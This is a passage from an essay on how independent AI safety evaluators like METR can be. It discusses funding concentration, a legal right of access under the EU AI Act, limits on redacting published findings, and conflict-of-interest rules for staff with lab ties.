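More grantmakers would give groups that now depend on a few of them other places to apply for money. Suppose ten grantmakers judge an unusual project independently, and each has a 20 percent chance of supporting it. The chance that at least one supports it is 89 percent. If all ten think alike, that chance could be as low as 20 percent. New grantmakers therefore help much more if they judge projects differently than existing grantmakers do. Some individual donors can also pay for lobbying and political campaigns that a foundation can't support.

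A bad project also needs only one funder, so a campaign that nine grantmakers correctly think will embarrass the whole field can still go ahead if a tenth disagrees. That's a reason for grantmakers to tell each other why they rejected a project, but not a reason to give each other a veto.

Coefficient has asked other funders to correct its blind spots, but Transformer pointed out that this works only if Anthropic's employees don't leave their giving decisions to Coefficient. Those employees also tend to share a worldview with the people who run the existing safety groups. Twenty new grantmakers advising them could still leave the field with one source of wealth and roughly one set of opinions. Recruiting some grantmakers from outside effective altruism, funded by money from outside AI, would change more.

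### A legal right of access

A legal right of access could prevent a lab from ending an evaluator's access, which none of the remedies so far would do. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to the most capable general-purpose models so it can evaluate them. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules specifying that this includes the models' weights (the numbers that determine how they behave), the systems they run on, and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It thought the added detail would reduce the risk of long legal battles.

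The right belongs to the Commission, so METR could use it only if the Commission appointed METR to act on its behalf. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop its AI Office held on how qualified and independent such evaluators should be. If the Commission chose the evaluators, they would worry less about displeasing a lab and more about displeasing the Commission.

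A legal right of access also doesn't guarantee that a lab's staff will be helpful. They may explain more to an evaluator they invited and trust than to an inspector they fear, and even an evaluator with full access to the lab's systems can miss things that staff don't mention. The best arrangement might be for evaluators to work by invitation, with the government keeping the power to send them in if the lab withdraws the invitation.

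An evaluator also needs the right to publish what it finds. In November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The AI Evaluator Forum wants redactions to be temporary and limited to protecting intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers, which might well be an acceptable reason under those limits. Even then, a time limit would let readers eventually check METR's reasoning.

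### The rules applied to one evaluator

A hypothetical evaluator has a budget of $10 million, of which $6 million comes from a foundation that keeps half its wealth in one lab's shares. Five people are assessing that lab, and two have close friends there. Nobody has a job offer from the lab, owns its shares or takes its money. The table shows what would happen if the evaluator adopted each remedy.

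| Remedy | Donor's lab shares | Friends at the lab |
|---|---|---|
| METR's ban on lab-linked gifts | Not covered, because the foundation isn't a lab employee | Not covered |
| METR's reasonable-person test | Covered only if it counts as a conflict of the staff | Covered |
| Transluce's policy | Not covered | Staff must report potential conflicts, but friendship doesn't automatically bar them |
| Coefficient's relationship lists | Not covered | Covered |
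| AEF-1's checklist | Not covered, according to Bak-Coleman | Left to the general duty to disclose |
| Waiting period | Not covered | Not covered |
| Donor sells the shares | Removed | Unchanged |
| A levy replaces the donor | Removed | Unchanged |
| Legal right of access | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The evaluator could follow most of these rules without disclosing the donor's shares. If it published a report so damaging that the lab's share price halved, the foundation would lose a quarter of its wealth. If the foundation then cut all its grants by a quarter, the evaluator would lose $1.5 million, or 15 percent of its budget. The evaluator would survive, but its director might have the potential loss in mind while editing the report.

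Two additional rules would fix most of the problem. First, the evaluator could ask any donor who supplies more than a tenth of its budget how much of their wealth is in lab shares, and publish the answer. The donor might refuse to answer, as Moskovitz and Tuna's spokesman did when asked which nonprofit held their shares. The evaluator would then have to waive the rule or give up most of its income. Second, the evaluator could let the two people with friends at the lab work on the assessment but leave the final verdict to the other three.

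### How strict the rules can be

Gyges thinks METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. Applying those rules to the whole field could leave very few people to evaluate labs. Suppose that at a 36-person evaluator, 12 people worked at a lab within the past four years and another 12 have close friends at one. If the evaluator barred both groups from assessing any lab, it would have 12 people left to assess all the labs.

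Strict rules about money would be just as costly. The money behind Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund depends or may depend on lab shares. A group that refused their grants for that reason would give up access to about 72 percent of the field's expected funding for 2026. Some of the remaining 28 percent comes from people who work at labs.

The groups that could most easily comply with a rule against social ties might not be the ones critics have in mind. A large consulting firm can find staff with no friends at the lab, but it may also want to sell the lab's products or advise customers who use them, as Accenture does with Anthropic. A rule that excluded METR for its friendships but admitted Accenture despite its business interests would make evaluation look more professional without making it more independent.

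According to Bak-Coleman, when American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, an expert with ties to the maker of a drug or a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations the tie affects. An AI evaluator could do the same. A former Anthropic engineer could explain how the company's monitoring works and where it might fail, while colleagues without close ties decided whether to call the risk "low." The engineer might still sway them, but they could ask for the evidence and disagree. Even a small evaluator could probably find two or three people to make that decision, and if not, it could borrow them from a university.
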